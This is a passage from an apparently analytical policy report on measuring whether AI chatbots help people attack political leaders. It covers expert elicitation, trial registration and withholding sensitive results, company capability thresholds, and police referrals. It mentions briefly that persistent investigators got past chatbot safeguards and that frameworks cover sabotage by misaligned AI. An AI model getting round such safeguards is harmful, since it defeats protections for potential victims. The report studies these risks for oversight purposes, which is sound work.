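Experts will have to estimate some of these quantities, because a trial would be unethical or impossible. An unstructured discussion is a poor way to get their estimates, since the most senior or confident person may sway everyone else. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol. Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses them, everyone revises their own estimates, and the researchers combine the results. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies in that range.

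Murray and colleagues also checked whether their reviewers were paying attention. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with plentiful data on past attacks. Specialists in protecting leaders have far fewer cases to learn from. Experts also badly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial, with or without AI.

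The procedure is also slow and can take up to a month of part-time work for one type of attack. Murray and colleagues have tried replacing some of the experts with AI models. The models' estimates were consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong.

Expert estimates are most useful when they are specific enough to be proven wrong. If a panel predicts that a new model will double the number of serious plots that police find within two years, people can later check whether the number doubled. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the danger is consistent with almost any outcome.

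### What to publish and what to withhold

Like the Active Site team, researchers should register their main measure of success, the size of effect they care about and the rules for excluding participants before a trial begins. Under the guidelines, a public register is preferable, but Vaccaro and colleagues propose a secure one, run by national AI safety institutes, because the plan for a dangerous experiment might help an attacker. A trial that uses a food festival can have a public plan. For studies that involve harmful requests or experts' views on real attacks, a secure register is better, with a public notice that the study exists so that nobody can withhold the results unnoticed.

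The published result should say who took part, which model they used, what the control group had and how long everyone worked. These details are often missing. One practitioner said that it was hard to tell from companies' reports whether participants had been given a day or a week. The guidelines include a template for a careful claim, and a result from the festival exercise, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

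Among adults with no experience of organising events, 45% of those given access to the model for eight hours wrote a workable plan, compared with 30% of those who had only a search engine. Access to the model raised the share by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 25). Applying this result to other tasks, users or models would require further evidence.

A trial with about 175 people in each group could support a claim of that precision. The last sentence matters most here, because journalists might report the result as a finding about assassins.

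Some material should stay private. Under the guidelines, researchers should share their data, instructions and prompts, which is good practice for a study of office work. For a study of violence, publishing the harmful prompts and the chatbot's answers could give attackers the help the study was meant to measure. Experts' comments on why a plan would fail are sensitive for the same reason, as are results for individual steps, which could show an attacker where AI is most useful. An overall figure with its uncertainty gives the public most of what it needs.

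Outsiders cannot check results that are kept secret, and a company might call a result dangerous when it is merely embarrassing. Practitioners suggested advisory boards of scientists and security specialists to review what is too risky to publish, and tiered access, in which vetted people see more than the public does. An independent reviewer could then confirm that the published summary matches the full data. The company whose model is being tested should not decide what to withhold, and the report should say who paid for the study.

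## How much uplift should count

A trial can estimate how much an AI system helps people, but someone must still decide how much help is too much. AI companies have decided this in advance for a few dangers, such as biological weapons, but not for attacks on political leaders or for violence with ordinary weapons in general.

### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release. Developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks, and they test new models against those thresholds.

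OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High level, and even while developing one that reaches the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became the first model to reach Critical in September 2026, for its cybersecurity skills. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released it, so crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily keep a model from the public.

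Companies can change these promises. Anthropic at first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow unilaterally.

California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. If a company leaves a danger out of its framework, then, this kind of oversight mostly does not cover it either.

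### Which dangers the frameworks cover

The table lists the main dangers covered by three companies' frameworks and by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research |
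| Google DeepMind, as reviewed in December 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI |

None of the four has a category for conventional violence or for attacks on individuals. Anthropic mentions weapons development as a field where automated research could upset the balance of power, but that threshold applies to AI that can do the work of large teams of leading researchers, not to a chatbot that helps one person. The EU code expects signatories to look for other large risks to public security, so a company could in principle add assassination to its list.

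OpenAI may soon change the categories. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

Harmful manipulation comes closest to what may have happened to Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot probably strengthened his resolve. Google DeepMind includes this danger in its framework, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other rules and to investigations of misuse.

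Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies they reviewed covered two to four kinds of danger, and that most did not explain why they left others out. OpenAI publishes conditions that a danger must meet to be included, but not why it thinks particular dangers fail them.

A company's usage policy can forbid uses of a model that its framework doesn't cover. OpenAI forbids people to use its services for violence, so anyone who asks ChatGPT for help with an assassination is already breaking its rules. Anthropic leaves harms short of catastrophe to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. But a usage policy doesn't require the company to find out, before release, how much a model would help a would-be assassin.

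### How much help is "meaningful"?

Even for the dangers they cover, companies rarely define how much uplift would cross a threshold. Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they scored.

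The newer version has similar wording, though. Anthropic's threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. OpenAI's depends on whether a model provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance". Suppose a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 30% to 45%, as in the invented result from the festival exercise. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether that was meaningful, and a company in a hurry to release the model could choose the more convenient answer.

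Companies could use numbers instead, as Gupta and colleagues did with their 10% limit for "material" uplift. Anthropic itself uses a number for automated AI research, where one way to reach the threshold is by doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair point about choosing tests, but a company could still say how large a result would worry it, and publicly revise the figure if it proved to be a bad one.

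The baselines are clearer than the thresholds. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, so a model cannot pass the assessment merely because its predecessor was almost as capable.

But several companies also judge their risks relative to their competitors'. Stelling and colleagues fear this could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic may still defend a release partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and a separate trust must approve the risk report.

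### Should companies assess this threat separately?

The argument for a separate assessment has three steps:

1. Companies mostly set thresholds by how many people could die.
2. Killing a leader may cause only one death, but it can change a country's institutions or worsen a war.
3. A model could therefore make such killings much more likely without reaching any threshold.

The first step is mostly right. OpenAI reserves its framework for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It says it handles many lesser harms elsewhere and set the bar high so that the worst dangers get enough attention. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. But both companies also consider harms other than deaths. Anthropic's idea of catastrophe includes the "fundamental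 destabilization of global systems", and a large war could meet either company's definition.

The second step is true of some leaders. Jones and Olken found that institutions changed after autocrats were killed, but not after democratic leaders were, and their evidence on war was weaker. But averages can hide rare disasters. If one killing in 200 set off a war in which 100,000 people died, the average would be about 500 deaths per killing, even if each of the other 199 caused only one death. These numbers are invented, and 59 killings of leaders in 130 years are far too few to estimate the real ones.

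The possibility of a rare disaster does not by itself justify a capability threshold, because many other crimes might also lead to disaster. For example, a fraud could bring down a bank and start a financial crisis, but nobody concludes that companies need a capability threshold for fraud.

The third step is also true, but only partly because of the emphasis on mass casualties. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same cost with the tools of 2021.

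An attack on a leader easily meets the condition in OpenAI's framework that the harm be irremediable, since nobody can reverse a death. It's unclear whether the threat can be measured, because nobody has validated a proxy task for it. The attack most clearly fails the "net new" condition, since Tetsuya Yamagami killed Shinzo Abe alone, with few resources, before ChatGPT existed. Even if OpenAI lowered its severity threshold from thousands of deaths to one, this threat would probably still fall outside the framework.

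Requiring the outcome to be new seems too strict for this purpose. If AI raised a lone attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%, the outcome would not be new, but it would be ten times as likely. OpenAI apparently doesn't apply this condition strictly, because its High level is meant for large increases in existing risks.

### Three replies

People have attacked leaders for centuries without AI, which is a good reason to doubt that attackers need it. This high baseline doesn't show that AI adds nothing, though, because nobody knows how many would-be attackers give up or fail without it.

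The evidence of uplift is thin, partly because nobody has published a trial. Withholding a useful model on such evidence would be hard to justify, but a company cannot reasonably cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to run a trial. This is especially so when a trial with a harmless proxy would cost little compared with developing a new model.

The strongest reply is that general safeguards may already cover the threat. A chatbot that refuses to help someone kill a neighbour should also refuse if the target is a prime minister. GAO's tests showed that persistent investigators could get past such safeguards, but stronger ones would protect both targets. Companies can check whether the safeguards work equally well for both. Refusal rates in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark varied widely by subject, so it would be sensible to include political violence in routine compliance tests, as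 CCDH did.

A threshold for this threat also faces a practical objection. The dangerous knowledge in biology is fairly specialised, so a company can restrict it without affecting most of a model's uses. An attacker targeting a leader would mostly want a chatbot for research and planning, which are also among the most common reasons to use one. A company that withheld every model good at planning would therefore have almost nothing to release.

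A separate capability threshold therefore seems hard to justify at present, but a modest separate assessment seems justifiable. It could consist of political scenarios in existing compliance tests and an occasional human uplift trial with a proxy task. The case for a threshold would become much stronger if novices in such a trial succeeded three times as often with a model as with a search engine, or if criminal trials of plotters showed that AI had repeatedly supplied something essential.

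How much uplift should count also depends on how a company would respond to it. Refusing one request takes a little of an innocent user's time, so even a small chance of uplift can justify it. Withholding a model deprives every user of it, so it needs much better evidence. Reporting someone to the police depends on how dangerous the person is, so a company that sees a user preparing to shoot a president has reason to call the police even if the chatbot has given no help.

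### Refusal and detection

OpenAI announced new restrictions on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even if the information is available elsewhere online. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. ChatGPT will also become more cautious when a user's recent conversations show warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply stricter limits to people it believes are under 18, even without such signs.

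Blocking information that anyone can look up may still hinder attackers who would not bother to search for it, but it also gives worse answers to historians, journalists and people who work in threat assessment.

Like the safety frameworks, the limits on past attacks focus on mass attacks, and the killing of one politician may not count as one. The response to warning signs doesn't have this gap, because it depends on the user's behaviour rather than the number of intended victims.

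OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes several stages in its response to users who threaten others. OpenAI handles most cases itself, for example by banning the user. It investigates a small number more closely and notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to other people.

This standard could be hard to apply to someone like Chail. A reviewer might not have considered the danger imminent until the week before he went to Windsor, and even then might have mistaken his messages to an imaginary companion for role play. Companies may do better to ask whether a threat is specific and serious, and use its timing to decide how urgently to act.

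### What the prosecutors asked for

On 3 December 2026, 21 US prosecutors from Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, including all five of New York City's district attorneys, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, asking them to do more to prevent gun violence. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want chatbots to withhold information that could help someone carry out a shooting. They also want chatbots to switch to a crisis mode if a user who is interested in firearms shows violent or suicidal intent, and to stay in that mode even if the user rephrases the request or calls it role play.

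The prosecutors also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. Companies should publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

The prosecutors were responding to a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, not to attacks on leaders. But people who attack leaders also mostly use conventional weapons, so these measures would apply to many of them without a special rule for political attacks. The letters are evidence that officials are concerned, but weaker evidence that AI gives attackers uplift.

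The prosecutors criticise OpenAI because its ban on using ChatGPT for weapons does not specifically mention firearms. This seems a minor fault, because firearms are weapons. Their complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police is more serious. A company with full discretion can choose not to report a case like Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI flagged the attacker's conversations but did not act adequately on them. Families of victims have since sued OpenAI (NBC Palm Springs, *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026).

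### The case against reporting more users

Pressure from courts and prosecutors may push companies to report too many people. A missed attacker can lead to lawsuits and headlines, while a student questioned by police over an angry remark will probably never make the news.

Serious plotters are so rare that even an accurate system will flag mostly innocent people. As an invented example, suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 are seriously planning violence. Software that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99.9% of the innocent people and recognised 80% of the planners, the company would report 72 planners and about 100 innocent people to the police.

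OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for judging that figure. The referrals could involve more than 200 dangerous people, or a handful of dangerous people and many misunderstandings. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. That report would be most useful if it gave the number of referrals that led police to a serious plan.

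Reducing false alarms can mean less privacy. In the invented example, the reviewers kept the police away from almost all of the innocent users, but only by reading the private conversations of 100,000 of them. People tell chatbots about illness, grief and anger that they hide from their families. If they expect a visit from the police, some will stop, including a few whom a calm reply might have talked out of violence, as may have happened with Chail.

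Reporting threats against leaders also carries a political risk that reporting threats against schools does not. Governments sometimes invent or exaggerate plots to imprison their opponents, and a rule that required companies to report anything hostile to a president would help them do it. Many democracies have protesters who mean no physical harm, like the man who landed a drone on the Japanese prime minister's office. It would be safer to apply the same standard to a president as to anyone else, and report specific threats of violence but not hatred of a government. A company would still have to decide which countries' police it can trust with a user's name.

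Open-weight models limit what these measures can achieve, because a careful plotter could switch to a copy that nobody monitors. Reporting could still help. If it stopped 40% of the plotters who used commercial chatbots, and a quarter of them moved to open-weight models to avoid it, reporting would still stop 30% of the original group. But the plotters who moved would probably be more careful than the rest, and may also be more dangerous.
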